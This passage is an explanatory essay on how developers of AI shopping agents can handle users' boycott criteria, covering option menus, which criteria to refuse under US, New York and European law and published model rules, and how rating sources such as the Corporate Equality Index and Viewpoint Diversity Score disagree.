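The later menu shows that whether a menu is lopsided depends on the question being voted on. Vanguard calls this one balanced, and it includes one policy for ESG and one against, from Egan-Jones. But company boards usually oppose shareholders' climate proposals, so on those votes the board-aligned policy tends to agree with Egan-Jones, which puts two policies on one side and one on the other. The two policies can disagree on electing directors, because Egan-Jones recommends voting against some directors of companies that have performed badly for a long time.

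Participation grew from 82,000 investors in 2025 to 507,000 in 2026, and from $9 billion in assets to $151 billion. Participants are still only about 2% of the nearly 22 million people Vanguard counts as eligible, and they hold about 4% of the roughly $4 trillion in eligible assets. The trustees' policy applies to everyone else. Uptake was higher among clients who held the funds directly with Vanguard, and Vanguard (2025) expected it to pass 10% in that group.

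Vanguard's executives treat the results as a success. John Galloway, who leads its work with investors, says that investors hold diverse views on how companies should be run and that those views deserve a hearing. The figures give him some support, since 72% of the participating assets went to a policy other than the fund's own in 2026. *Vanguard Finds Younger Investors Choose ESG Voting Policy at Twice the Rate* (Segal, 2026) reports that 38.8% of investors under 30 picked the ESG policy, compared with 16.2% of those aged 62 to 80. A single policy would have overruled many investors in both groups.

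A sceptic can reply that Vanguard still controls almost all the votes, since about 96% of eligible assets follow the default. Vanguard also chose the policies investors can pick from. It explains in a footnote that three of the five leave room for judgement by whoever applies them, so the result may differ from what the investor expected. The other two follow a mechanical rule. Someone who picks the ESG policy gets Glass Lewis's idea of ESG, much as someone who ticks "Discriminates" gets the developer's idea of discrimination.

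The programme gives half a million people a say they didn't have before, but it hasn't made Vanguard politically neutral, because its default and its menu still determine most of what happens. The ESG policy's share fell from 18% to 12% in a year, which Vanguard attributes to the new funds that had joined. Among investors in its ESG stock fund, the policy's share rose from 73% in 2023 to 78% in 2026. A shopping agent's most popular causes will likewise depend on who has signed up, so a developer should be careful about using such results to redesign a menu.

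### Fixed menu, open marketplace or free text

Vanguard chooses every option on its fixed menu, which makes the menu easy to inspect. Anyone can read five policies, compare them and complain that one is missing, and users know roughly what each option means before they choose. But a fixed menu serves people only as well as its writers understand them. One reader, for example, wanted an "Old School Republican" option that Hall's prototype lacked.

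An open marketplace like Buycott's lets users fill such gaps without waiting for the developer to notice them, and it suits causes too small or too local for a company to research. The developer gives up editorial control over which causes are listed, but how it ranks them on the front page becomes more important. Organised groups can exploit that ranking by getting their members to join a cause all at once. Users may also believe that the developer has checked a list that a stranger copied from Wikipedia.

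Free text lets Paul type his complaint without finding a box for it, and it has no front page, but the developer can still influence what he writes. People facing an empty box tend to want an example. If the grey text inside reads "e.g. companies that harm the environment", the developer has written a menu with one item. Suggestions that appear as the user types are a longer, ranked menu. Typing doesn't protect people from these influences. The participants who chose between charities wrote their answers in an open text field, and the grouping still moved them by 32 points. Free text also works best for people who already know what they object to and can put it into words.

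The larger problem is that the language model can recreate the lopsided menu where nobody sees it. Suppose Nora types "avoid companies that are bad for gay and transgender staff", and the model checks written protections, partner benefits, health cover, past lawsuits and public statements. Paul types "avoid companies that are unfair to men", and the model checks only for lawsuits, which repeats the five-to-one menu. The developer didn't write these criteria, but it chose the model and decided how to instruct it. Paul could have counted the boxes on a written menu, but with free text he would have to ask the agent what it checked for him and also find out what it checked for Nora.

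Free text is still the best starting point, because it is the only design that lets users raise a cause nobody anticipated. When the agent drafts a criterion for approval, it can also list the kinds of conduct it will look for, with boxes the user can untick and room to add more. A searchable menu in shuffled order can sit beside the text box for people who want ideas. The menu can also include campaigns by outside groups, each with its author's name and the date somebody last checked the list.

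The developer can then measure how much its menu steers users by showing a random half of new users a version that splits Nora's causes finely and groups Paul's, and showing the other half the reverse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of the first half and 24% of the second choose at least one of Nora's causes, while 15% and 18% choose at least one of Paul's. In that case, splitting a side's causes raises the share of users who choose any of them by 6 points for Nora's side and 3 for Paul's. If merging the boxes on both sides brings the results close together, the developer has an easy way to reduce its influence, though people who knew what they wanted would lose the precision of separate boxes.

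## Deciding which boycott criteria to refuse

A text box that accepts any cause also accepts causes that the developer does not want to support. Suppose a third invented user, Dale, types "avoid shops owned by Muslims". If the agent refuses, the developer has made a value judgement that Dale's reason for not buying is unacceptable. The federal exemption for judgements that users prompt would hardly cover this one, because Dale prompted the opposite.

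If the agent complies, it does much more than Dale could do alone. He may know who owns the shops on his street, but an agent can search names, registers and news reports for the owners of every shop that sells online, and do the same for anyone else who asks. In an invented example, a Muslim-owned shop has 1,000 customers, 80 of whom would rather not buy from a Muslim. If only 10 of the 80 know who owns it, the shop loses 10 customers without the agent and 80 if they all use it. The owner can't win them back by changing how he runs the shop.

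Refusing Dale's criterion isn't necessarily partisan. A developer that also refuses to let users boycott shops owned by evangelical Christians, or by atheists, treats all these users equally. But it still isn't neutral, because it takes a side against Dale and others who think he should be free to shop as he likes. Giving users control can't settle that disagreement, because the disagreement is about how much control users should have.

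### Neighbouring requests

Few requests are as clear as Dale's. In 2025 many Canadians stopped buying American goods, partly to protest US tariffs. Hardly anyone would call that bigotry, because they objected to a government's policy, although they also hurt American companies that opposed the tariffs. A criterion that excludes companies run by Americans goes further, because it also excludes a Toronto bakery whose owner left Ohio thirty years ago. A criterion like this comes close to Dale's if people associate the nationality with a single ethnic group.

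A company's managers choose to donate to a political party and could stop. If a developer refused to let users boycott companies over these donations, the refusal would protect the companies that give the most and the party that gets most of their money. A nervous developer might still want to refuse, because this request is more openly partisan than similar ones.

Union labour is harder to classify because recognising a union is partly the company's decision, but workers decide whether to join. A shopper who avoids unionised companies penalises workers for joining. Other shoppers want to buy only from unionised companies. A developer that wants to treat both groups of shoppers equally has to accept both criteria or neither.

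### What the law restricts, and for whom

Most boycott law binds people other than ordinary shoppers. The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co* (1982). In 1966 several hundred Black people at a local NAACP meeting in Mississippi launched a boycott of white merchants to make civic and business leaders accept demands for racial equality. They won support mainly through speeches and nonviolent picketing, though some people made threats or used violence. Mississippi's courts held the boycotters liable for the merchants' losses, but the Supreme Court reversed the judgment without dissent. Justice Stevens wrote that the boycott mixed criminal elements with protected ones.

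The ruling in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* made economic boycotts a form of constitutionally protected expression, according to Middle Tennessee State University's article on the case. The ruling limits what governments can do to boycotters but doesn't oblige a private company to help them, so the First Amendment leaves a developer free to refuse any criterion it dislikes.

Section 1981 of title 42 of the US Code, originally from the Civil Rights Act of 1866, gives people of every race the same right to make contracts, and it binds private parties, including buyers. In *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), a Black entrepreneur's company had sued Comcast for refusing to carry its television channels. The Supreme Court held that the company had to show that Comcast would have made the deal if not for race. If an agent drops a shop solely because its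 owner is Black, the shop would seem to meet that test, but it is doubtful that it could win a case against a shopper it had never dealt with. The statute covers race and ethnic ancestry but not religion as such, so Dale's request may fall outside it.

New York's Human Rights Law is much broader. As printed in Justia's *2025 New York Laws* (2025), it forbids "any person" to boycott or refuse to buy from someone because of characteristics such as race, creed, national origin, citizenship, sex or sexual orientation. It therefore binds Dale as well as companies. The characteristic can belong to the seller or to its stockholders, managers, employees, suppliers or customers. The law also forbids wilfully doing anything that enables such a boycott, and separately forbids aiding and abetting. It exempts boycotts connected with labour disputes and boycotts that protest unlawful discrimination.

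| Criterion | What it concerns | New York's boycott clause |
|---|---|---|
| Shops owned by members of one religion | The owners | Covers it, under "creed" |
| A country's goods | The product, and indirectly a government | Unclear, because it lists suppliers' national origin but not the origin of goods |
| Companies run by a country's citizens | The managers | Covers it, under "citizenship" or "national origin" |
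| Companies that donate to a party | The company's conduct | Doesn't cover it, because political opinion isn't on the list |
| Companies that employ union labour | The company's conduct and its workers' choices | Doesn't cover it, because union membership isn't on the list |
| Preference for minority-owned shops | The owners | Could cover it, as discrimination against other owners |

New York's law can also apply to a developer in California. Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 298-A* covers acts outside the state against New York residents or against corporations authorised to do business there, which must include most national retailers.

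Federal export rules forbid American companies and residents to take part in boycotts that foreign governments impose on countries friendly to the United States. Congress had the Arab League's boycott of Israel in mind. The rules apply to people who intend to comply with or support the foreign boycott, such as an exporter who promises a buyer abroad that its goods contain no Israeli parts. A shopper who avoids dates grown in Israel out of conviction has no such intent. But a developer might, if it built a menu option from a foreign government's blacklist at that government's request.

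Many US states also have laws against boycotts of Israel. Most apply to companies that want state contracts, which typically must certify that they aren't boycotting Israel. A federal appeals court upheld Arkansas's law in 2022, reasoning that a company's decisions about what to buy aren't in themselves expression, though judges in several other states had blocked similar laws. These laws don't stop individuals from avoiding Israeli goods, but a developer that sells its agent to a state government may have to sign the certification, and would then need to know whether letting users boycott Israel counts as boycotting it.

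French courts convicted activists of inciting economic discrimination after they asked supermarket customers in Alsace not to buy Israeli products. In *Baldassi v. France* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights held that the convictions violated the activists' freedom of expression, because their call was political speech on a matter of public interest. The court added that states may still punish calls that turn into incitement to violence, hatred or intolerance. The judgment binds states, and it concerned people calling for a boycott, not a company that carries one out for its customers.

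None of these cases involved an AI agent, so a developer has to guess how the courts would treat one. New York's word "wilfully", for example, is hard to apply. A developer that offered Dale a ready-made "Muslim-owned" box would clearly be enabling his boycott on purpose, but it is less clear whether a developer acts wilfully when its model obeys a sentence that no employee has read. A court might also find that the First Amendment protects some boycotts that New York's clause seems to forbid.

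### Developers' published rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, has three rules that bear on boycott criteria. A model helping users make decisions shouldn't discriminate or show preference based on protected traits unless the law or the context requires it. It mustn't generate hateful content about protected groups. It should also refuse to help with anything illegal once a user has indicated that intent, so in New York it would have to refuse Dale for that reason too.

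The version with these rules dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention no change to any of the three in the updates of December 2025 and August 2026, though the August update included some unspecified small changes. All three are "Root" rules, which neither users nor outside developers can override. A start-up that builds a shopping agent on OpenAI's model therefore has to accept these refusals, even if it would rather serve everyone.

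It isn't obvious how the fairness rule applies to shopping. OpenAI's example is a model that should give the same proof the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria. Any bias there would come from the model, but in Dale's case it comes from the user and the model only carries it out. A closer example is a user who asks for a roommate advertisement with the condition "no white people". The model should write the advertisement but leave the condition out. If the condition is "no parents", the model should include it.

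These two answers depend on OpenAI's view of which characteristics deserve protection. New York's list includes familial status, which broadly means having children at home, so the state's boycott clause would treat refusing to buy from parents much like refusing to buy from white people. A developer that follows OpenAI's examples would refuse different criteria from one that follows New York's statute, though both could say they oppose discrimination.

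OpenAI also tells its models to assume good intentions in unclear cases, and never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. This is hard to apply to "avoid Israeli shops", which could refer to goods from Israel, companies based there or shops owned by Israelis elsewhere. An agent has to ask which the user means before it can apply the criterion, but the answer will also determine whether it should refuse.

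Other companies' documents are more general. Meta's 2024 policy for its Llama 3 models banned discrimination in providing jobs, credit, housing and essential goods and services, which fits a shopkeeper who turns customers away better than someone boycotting a shop. Google's prohibited-use policy of December 2024 banned using its models for hatred or hate speech, and quietly avoiding a shop isn't obviously either. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to weigh equal treatment against other values, including people's autonomy. None of these passages gives Dale a clear answer, though all three companies may have changed their rules since.

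Written rules are also an imperfect guide to what a model does. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, published on OpenAI's own blog, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts that cover every text-related section of the Model Spec. The models complied in 72% to 89% of cases, with GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. They used everyday text conversations and another OpenAI model as the grader, and they left out situations in which the model acts as an agent. The results therefore don't show how often an agent would refuse Dale's criterion.

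### Refuse only what is illegal

With this policy, the developer relies on decisions that legislators and judges have already made. They have a mandate that the developer lacks, and users can look up the rules. It would also keep the developer out of arguments about party donors and union labour, since shoppers may lawfully avoid either. (US regulators have acted over exclusion lists in advertising, but there the concern was companies acting together.)

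The policy works badly when the law varies from place to place. New York law forbids Dale's boycott. If he moved to a state with no comparable law, Section 1981 might not forbid it, and the agent could then start helping him. The law can also be wrong, or at least a higher court may later decide that it was. A developer with this policy would have had to refuse to help the Claiborne boycotters while Mississippi's judgment against them stood.

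Suppose, too, that Nora asks the agent to prefer minority-owned shops. New York's boycott clause has no exemption for that. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Fearless Fund, an investment firm, had probably violated Section 1981 by limiting a grant contest to businesses owned by Black women. Buying a candle is very different from running a grant contest, and Nora is very unlikely to end up in court. But a cautious lawyer might still tell the developer to refuse her request, so a policy meant to avoid political judgements could block something many people consider admirable.

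### Refuse criteria about who people are

The developer could instead refuse criteria about owners' identity and accept criteria about companies' conduct. A company that loses customers over its donations can stop donating, but a shopkeeper can't change his ancestry and shouldn't have to change his religion. Boycotts based on identity also punish individuals for what other members of their group have done. And to apply identity criteria, the agent would have to compile something like a register of shopkeepers by religion, which would be dangerous even if nobody boycotted anyone.

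Some criteria are hard to classify. "Avoid companies that close on Saturdays for religious reasons" describes conduct but mainly excludes companies with Jewish and Seventh-day Adventist owners. A developer could check for this by comparing the companies a criterion excludes with the conduct the user says they object to. The Claiborne boycott is a harder case. Its organisers had demands that leaders could meet, but they boycotted white merchants, so an agent that refused all racial criteria would have refused to help them.

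Under this distinction, the agent also treats Nora and Paul unequally. Nora's preference for minority-owned shops concerns who owns the shops, so the agent refuses it. Paul's objection to companies that favour women in hiring concerns conduct, so the agent accepts it. The developer could make an exception for preferences that help disadvantaged groups, but it would then be adopting Nora's view that such preferences aren't discrimination. Either way, the developer has to take a side in her dispute with Paul.

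Whether preferring some shops is milder than avoiding others depends on how the agent carries out the preference. Suppose 10 of 100 shops are minority-owned. If the agent treats "prefer" as a filter, it excludes the other 90 because of who owns them. If it uses the preference only to break ties on price and quality, most purchases stay the same.

A reasonable compromise is for agents to use an owner's identity only to break ties, and only when the owner has chosen to publish it. Google, for example, has let businesses in the United States label themselves Black-owned since 2020. Nora could then prefer shops that call themselves minority-owned, and other users could prefer those that call themselves Christian-owned or veteran-owned. This respects owners' privacy and gives different political sides similar tools. But the developer still has to decide what to do about a shop that labels itself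 white-owned, and New York's clause might also apply to tie-breaks.

### Refuse nothing in private purchasing

Shoppers don't have to explain why they avoid a shop. Someone who sees the agent as an extension of the shopper may therefore find it presumptuous for a developer to inspect the shopper's motives. Refusals also do little to stop a determined user. Dale can find the names of twelve shops elsewhere and tell the agent to avoid them without saying why.

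This argument is strong when the user names the companies but weak when the agent has to compile the list. When Dale types twelve names, he has done the discriminating himself, and the agent adds almost nothing. When he types a religion, he is asking for research he couldn't easily do himself, and the developer knows what it is for. That research accounts for 70 of the 80 lost customers in the invented example. Complying would also expose the developer to legal risk in New York, and a company that builds on OpenAI's models couldn't adopt this policy without working around OpenAI's rules.

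Of the three policies, refusing criteria about identity seems the best starting point, as long as the developer also refuses whatever the law prohibits and lets users exclude companies by name. Its main drawback is that the developer has to decide how to treat minority-owned shops. The other two policies don't avoid this problem either, since one leaves the decision to uncertain law and the other requires the agent to serve Dale as well as Nora. The developer should publish its decision and reasons so that users who disagree can choose a different agent.

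The agent should also tell users when it refuses a criterion. OpenAI's rules generally forbid a model from quietly following hidden instructions if that would mislead the user. If an agent drops a criterion without saying so, the user will think the boycott is in force. Dale should see a message such as "I don't exclude shops because of their owners' religion. I can exclude companies you name, or companies that do something you object to." Testing the agent with matched requests, such as boycotts of Muslim owners and of Christian owners, or of donors to each party, can show whether the developer refuses evenly.

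## Choosing the data that say what a company has done

An agent needs evidence of which companies meet a boycott criterion before it can exclude any of them. Suppose Nora has approved the wording "avoid companies with weak protections for gay and transgender staff". The agent can understand this without knowing whether it applies to Nike. A developer is unlikely to investigate thousands of companies itself, so it will probably use data that others have collected. Many of the people who collect data on discrimination do so because they want companies to change, and they disagree about how.

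### Ratings by campaign groups

The best-known source for Nora's criterion is the Corporate Equality Index, which the Human Rights Campaign, an American LGBTQ rights group, launched in 2002. Only 13 companies got a perfect score that year, according to Fortune (2024), and 545 did in 2023. The group's educational arm describes the latest edition in the Human Rights Campaign Foundation's *State of the Workplace for LGBTQ+ Americans and Corporate Equality Index 2026* (2026). It covers 1,450 employers, each of which can earn up to 100 points:

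- 5 for a written non-discrimination policy that names sexual orientation and gender identity
- 50 for benefits, half of them for health insurance that covers transgender staff without exclusions
- 25 for workplace culture, such as training and staff groups
- 20 for outreach, such as recruiting LGBTQ applicants, and for standards that suppliers and charities must meet

The foundation can then deduct up to 25 points for public conduct such as lobbying against LGBTQ equality or dropping commitments under pressure from activists. Most of its information comes from a survey that companies fill in and support with documents.

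Under these weights, a company could have no written policy and still get 95 points. If Nora mainly wants staff to have written protection against being fired for being gay, the total could mislead her, so the developer needs the result for that one item. The foundation also doesn't deduct points for a general announcement about cutting diversity work unless the cut affects something it scores. Alder could therefore keep a perfect score after scrapping its diversity programme, even though that decision is half of Nora's complaint.

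Survey submissions from Fortune 500 companies (the largest in the United States by revenue) fell from 377 in 2025 to 131 in 2026. The foundation still rates companies that drop out, using their last checked survey and their public statements, and labels these ratings "unverified". Of the 376 Fortune 500 companies it rates using a current or earlier survey, about 245 are rated on old answers. A company that leaves can also lose most of its score. Harley-Davidson got 10 out of 100 after it withdrew, according to Newsday.

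The foundation says the withdrawals don't indicate a rollback, because no practice it measures became less common in the surveys it received. But the companies that kept submitting are probably the ones that kept their programmes. The Heritage Foundation's *The Corporate Equality Scorecard Nobody Asked for Is Finally in Retreat*, a hostile account by a conservative think tank, says the 2026 edition is also easier. Full marks for training now require one of four elements instead of four of five. A perfect score in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence than one in 2025, even though fewer companies got one (534, down from more than 750).

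Paul's nearest equivalent is the Viewpoint Diversity Score, published by a conservative Christian legal group. Alliance Defending Freedom's *2025 Business Index* (2025) scored 100 companies on 46 indicators of how they treat customers, staff and civil society. The group used public documents and a survey that some companies answered. It objects to staff training on ideas such as "unconscious bias" and to diversity requirements for suppliers. It also criticises companies for supporting the Human Rights Campaign, which it calls "hyper-partisan". (The Southern Poverty Law Center's *‘Viewpoint diversity’ advocacy promotes white nationalist talking points* (2024) in turn calls Alliance Defending Freedom a hate group.)

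The index measures respect for religious and political views, so it is an indirect guide to whether Birch favours women in hiring. It covers mainly finance and technology companies. Jerry Bowyer, one of its advisers, says in the report that it is "not designed as a way to build a list of companies to boycott", but the Human Rights Campaign Foundation is happy for people to use its own ratings when deciding where to shop.

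The 2026 edition covers 150 companies but uses only 30 indicators, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *ADF Business Index drives change in corporate America* (2026). Bank of America's score rose from 12% to 53% in a year, and East West Bancorp's from 7% to 60%. Both banks changed some policies. East West, for example, removed restrictions on "bigoted" and "offensive" speech from its online banking terms. But the indicators also changed, so an outsider can't tell how much of East West's 53-point rise came from its new policies and how much from the new scoring.

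Paul could also use ratings from the 1792 Exchange, which cover far more companies. The non-profit, founded in 2021 to steer companies "back to neutral on ideological issues", had rated more than 3,500 as lower, medium or high risk by September 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *1792 Exchange*. *10 Woke Offenders* (Trinko, 2023) reports that the risk is that a company will cancel a contract, boycott someone or deny service because of their views. A church could use the ratings to judge whether its bank might close its account, but Paul would learn little from them about how Birch hires managers, and a three-level rating leaves him little to check.

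### Government and court records

Official records, such as court rulings, don't come from campaigners, but some of the relevant ones aren't public. In the United States, a worker who wants to sue under the main federal discrimination law normally has to file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission first. A charge is only an allegation, and federal law bars the agency from publishing charges against named companies. The developer can therefore find out how many people alleged race discrimination last year, but it can't get a list of the charges against Alder.

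Lawsuits are public but a small and uneven sample. Most charges never reach a court, and many workers have signed contracts that send disputes to private arbitration. The government's choice of cases also changes with the administration. In early 2025 the commission moved to drop several lawsuits it had brought on behalf of transgender workers. Alliance Defending Freedom reports that around the same time the commission obtained settlements in which four large law firms promised to end unlawful diversity practices. A developer that relied on federal cases would have found more evidence for Paul's criterion that year and less for Nora's, without changing anything itself.

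Violation Tracker collects many of these records in one place. Good Jobs First, a watchdog group that studies corporate conduct, runs this free database of penalties and settlements since 2000. It includes employment discrimination along with pollution, fraud and much else, leaves out penalties below $5,000, and links subsidiaries to their parent companies. This makes it the most convenient of the official-record sources for an agent, though the developer still has to decide what counts. It could include:

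1. any complaint or lawsuit, which would exclude some companies that did nothing wrong
2. settlements as well as judgments, which would catch companies that paid to avoid a finding, and also some that paid because a trial would have cost more
3. judgments only, which would miss most misconduct

Simply counting cases would penalise big employers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a retailer with 400,000 staff has lost 20 discrimination cases and a shoemaker with 5,000 staff has lost two. The retailer has lost ten times as many cases, but only 5 per 100,000 staff, compared with the shoemaker's 40. But two cases are too few to show much about the shoemaker.

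### Political donations

Some users will want to avoid companies that fund one party. American companies can't give their own money directly to candidates for federal office. But a company can run a political action committee, which collects voluntary donations from its managers and shareholders, and its executives can give personally. The Federal Election Commission publishes both kinds of gift and records the employer of larger individual donors. Companies can also pay for independent campaigning or give to non-profits that don't have to name their donors, so the public record is incomplete.

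Goods Unite Us' *App* turns these records into a party label for each company. Its publisher calls it "politically agnostic" and says that both Democrats and Republicans use it. It counts donations by the company together with those by its senior employees. An invented example shows how much this can matter:

| Donor | To Republicans | To Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Company committee | $60,000 | $40,000 |
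| Senior employees, personally | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Total | $110,000 | $290,000 |

The company's donations are 60% Republican if the app counts only the committee's, but 72.5% Democratic if it adds personal gifts, which changes which party's supporters avoid the company. One argument for including personal gifts is that executives earn the money from the company's sales, so a shopper who minds where the money ends up has reason to care. But the company didn't make those gifts and can't fairly tell its staff how to vote, and one rich donor in a senior job could decide the label for everyone who works there. An agent could show the two totals separately and let the user choose, which takes little work because the records already separate them.

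Goods Unite Us says on its home page that it covers more than 7,000 companies, 800 politicians and 16 issues. It judges a company on an issue by the votes of the politicians the company gave money to. A company that gave to a senator because of her views on shipping tariffs can therefore get a mark for her vote on abortion. The senator does vote on abortion, but a user who reads "funds opponents of abortion rights" will probably assume that the company gave for that reason. Alliance Defending Freedom similarly takes points from companies that donate to members of Congress who sponsored bills it opposes.

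Other tools present the same kind of records in openly political terms. *Progressive Shopper*, a browser extension, puts a green ribbon on the sites of companies that mostly support Democrats and a red one on those that mostly give to Republicans. According to Chromeboard, it may also send users to competitors through affiliate links, which typically pay a commission, so its publisher may earn money when people switch. NOligarchy, another extension, covers only Amazon, Walmart and Target. It combines lobbying and donations with chief executives' pay, tax avoidance, share buybacks and legal penalties in one score, so someone who objects only to political donations could end up avoiding a retailer because of its share buybacks.

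### Why ratings of the same company disagree

Even professional raters with no declared cause disagree. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six agencies that sell investors ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance performance. The correlation between pairs of agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 means the ratings rise and fall together perfectly. Investors who bought different ratings could easily reach different conclusions about the same company.

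The researchers sorted each agency's indicators into common categories and rebuilt the ratings from them. In simplified form, a rating is

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each x is a company's result in one category and each w is the weight of that category. Two agencies can then disagree in three ways:

| Source of disagreement | What differs | Share of the disagreement | On a boycott list |
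|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | How the agencies measure the same category | 56% | One source reads Alder's written policy, and another counts lawsuits by its staff |
| Scope | Which categories they include | 38% | One source counts health insurance for transgender staff, and another ignores it |
| Weight | How much each category matters | 6% | Both count the policy, but it is worth 5 points in one source and 40 in the other |

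These agencies rate companies for investors, and two campaign groups with opposite aims would probably differ more in scope. But the breakdown suggests how much of the disagreement a developer can remove. Using only the item that matches the user's criterion, instead of the total score, removes differences in weight and many of those in scope. If the agencies' figures applied to other sources, that would eliminate at most 44% of the disagreement. Sources would still differ in measurement, because a company can have an excellent policy and ignore it, and one source may rate the policy while another rates the conduct.

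Berg and his co-authors also found that an agency that thinks well of a company overall tends to give it better marks in particular categories. They call this a rater effect. It makes the scores for individual items less independent than they look. A group that dislikes a company's lobbying might also judge its staff training more harshly, and the developer would have trouble detecting that from the published numbers.

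### From a record to a product

The agent also has to connect a company's record to a product for sale. In the Reuters trial, Muse bought Nike sneakers from Dick's Sporting Goods. The agent should skip the sneakers if Nora has excluded Nike, or look for the same pair elsewhere if she has excluded Dick's. But her criterion uses the word "companies", and she may not have thought about whether that means the maker, the shop or both.

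The developer also needs a rule for how large an ownership stake counts and how far up the chain of owners to go. Nike owns Converse, so someone who avoids Nike presumably wants to avoid Converse as well. The investment firm 3G Capital has owned Skechers since 2025, but it is much less clear that a complaint about another company in 3G's portfolio should count against a Skechers shoe. Some users do care who owns a brand, such as a customer quoted by Goods Unite Us who gave up Angel Soft toilet paper because Koch Industries owns it.

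A company can also be sold after the conduct in question, and Violation Tracker lists both its current parent and its parent at the time of the penalty. If the agent uses the current parent, the buyer inherits the record of managers it may have fired, while using the former parent directs the boycott at a company that no longer gets money from the business it sold. The former parent makes more sense for a user who wants to punish the people responsible, and the current parent makes more sense for one who wants to keep their money away from the business that did it.

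An agent that matches companies by name could confuse two companies that share one. Delta is the name of both a tap maker and an airline, so the agent could refuse to buy a tap because of something the airline did. Company registration numbers prevent most such errors, but campaign lists often give only names.

Evidence also ages at different rates. Companies returned their answers for the 2026 Corporate Equality Index in September 2025, and the foundation published it in February 2026. If the next edition also appears in February, an agent that waits for it will be using answers up to 17 months old. The foundation's deductions for public conduct last for the current cycle and one more, unless the company responds to the complaints. Court judgments never expire, so the developer has to choose a cut-off date or give older cases less weight. If a case's weight halves every five years, a 2009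 case counts in 2026 for about 9% as much as a new one.

Using the same threshold for every user can also be unfair, because scores run much higher in one campaign group's index than in the other's. The Fortune 500 companies with survey-based ratings in the Corporate Equality Index average 88 out of 100. In the 2025 Viewpoint Diversity Score, 99 of the 100 companies got less than 50%. A developer that excluded every company below 50 would leave Nora with most of the large companies in her index and Paul with one, a provider of payroll and personnel services. With the 2026 edition, he would have at least seven.

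The developer could instead exclude the worst fifth of each index, which would give both users boycotts of similar size. But then a company's exclusion would depend on how its rivals scored, and some companies would be excluded even if all of them behaved well. Agencies that rate companies for investors face the same decision. ISS STOXX sets the pass mark for its "Prime" label by industry, from C to B-, and requires better grades from oil companies than from education companies because oil companies do more damage. That may suit an investor who has to own something in every sector, but Nora might want the same standard for a shoemaker and a bank.

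Whatever the rule, some companies will be listed by mistake. The Human Rights Campaign Foundation notified companies with unverified ratings before publication and let them send updates, which is good practice. But a company that later resolves a complaint may have to wait for the next year's report. A developer can do better by publishing an address for corrections, showing the company the record behind its exclusion and updating the list within days. It should also keep a log of corrections, since an error in a shared source affects every user who relies on it. Large companies will use this process more than small ones because they have staff who look for such errors.

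### Five companies, four lists

The shoe example can show how these choices combine. Nora's boycott criterion is still weak protection for gay and transgender staff. Alder, Birch and Cedar keep their earlier scores from the first data provider, and the example now includes two more shoemakers, Elm and Fir. The developer is also considering a second provider that uses the same scale. All the scores are invented, and higher scores mean weaker protection.

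| Company | First index | Second index |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 60 | 65 |
| Birch | 5 | 10 |
| Cedar | 30 | 30 |
| Elm | 45 | 20 |
| Fir | 10 | 45 |

The correlation between the two indexes is 0.55, almost exactly the average that Berg and his co-authors found, so these providers disagree about as much as real ones do. Using the same two thresholds as before, 40 and 25, the developer can produce four exclusion lists:

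| Index and threshold | Companies excluded |
|---|---|
| First index, 40 | Alder, Elm |
| First index, 25 | Alder, Cedar, Elm |
| Second index, 40 | Alder, Fir |
| Second index, 25 | Alder, Cedar, Fir |

Alder is on every list, Birch is on none, and Cedar, Elm and Fir are each on two. The user's criterion therefore determines the result only for Alder and Birch. The result for Cedar depends on the threshold the developer sets, and the results for Elm and Fir depend on which index the developer chooses.

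One way to measure the overlap between two lists is to divide the number of companies on both by the number on either. If the developer changes the threshold and keeps the index, the overlap is 2/3. If it changes the index and keeps the threshold, the overlap is 1/3 at a threshold of 40 and 1/2 at a threshold of 25. If it changes both, the overlap is 1/4, because only Alder is on both lists and four companies are on at least one. In this example, changing the index alters the list more than changing the threshold does, but the opposite could be true if the indexes were more alike or the thresholds were further apart.

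None of the four lists is obviously wrong. Elm may have a poor written policy but few complaints from staff, and Fir may be the reverse. A developer could reasonably defend using either index, and Nora would never know that she would have been sold a pair from Elm if the developer had chosen the other one.

### Letting users pick the source

The developer could let users choose the data as well. Nora would select the Corporate Equality Index, Paul would select the 1792 Exchange or the Viewpoint Diversity Score, and the developer wouldn't have to decide which campaign group to believe. This solves a real problem. People reasonably trust organisations that share their values to investigate the things they care about, and Paul would be right to object if the Human Rights Campaign decided what counted as discrimination in his boycott profile. Naming the publisher on the screen also lets users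 look up its methods and complaints about it.

Letting users choose the data source works least well for those who have a complaint but no preferred index, which is probably most users. Few people who dislike discrimination, for example, have compared how two non-profits score companies. Users without a preference will take whatever source the developer has pre-selected.

The developer also decides which sources to offer. Some have no usable data feed, some are out of date and some were compiled hastily by unknown people, so the developer needs a quality standard. That standard can exclude more sources on one political side than on the other. Suppose the developer accepts only sources that cover at least 1,000 companies and publish their scoring in detail. The Corporate Equality Index qualifies. The Viewpoint Diversity Score covers too few companies, and the 1792 Exchange might not publish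 enough detail. The rule sounds technical and has no political purpose, but it could leave Paul with no sources. The developer could relax the rule or pay for research on the causes that existing sources cover badly. Research would be better for Paul, because with a poor source the tool would only appear to serve him as well as it serves users on the other side.

Companies that a source doesn't cover are a significant problem. Suppose the agent finds 40 companies selling running shoes. Nora's source has ratings for 20 of them, four of which are negative, while Paul's has ratings for only two, one of which is negative.

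| Treatment of unrated companies | Companies left for Nora | Companies left for Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 36 | 39 |
| Exclude them | 16 | 1 |

If the agent keeps unrated companies, Paul's boycott has little effect, and he may believe that 39 companies have passed a check when only one has. If it excludes them, he can buy shoes from only one company. Excluding them would also hurt small businesses. The Corporate Equality Index covers only employers with at least 500 full-time American staff, so a family shoemaker with a spotless record could not get onto Nora's list of acceptable companies.

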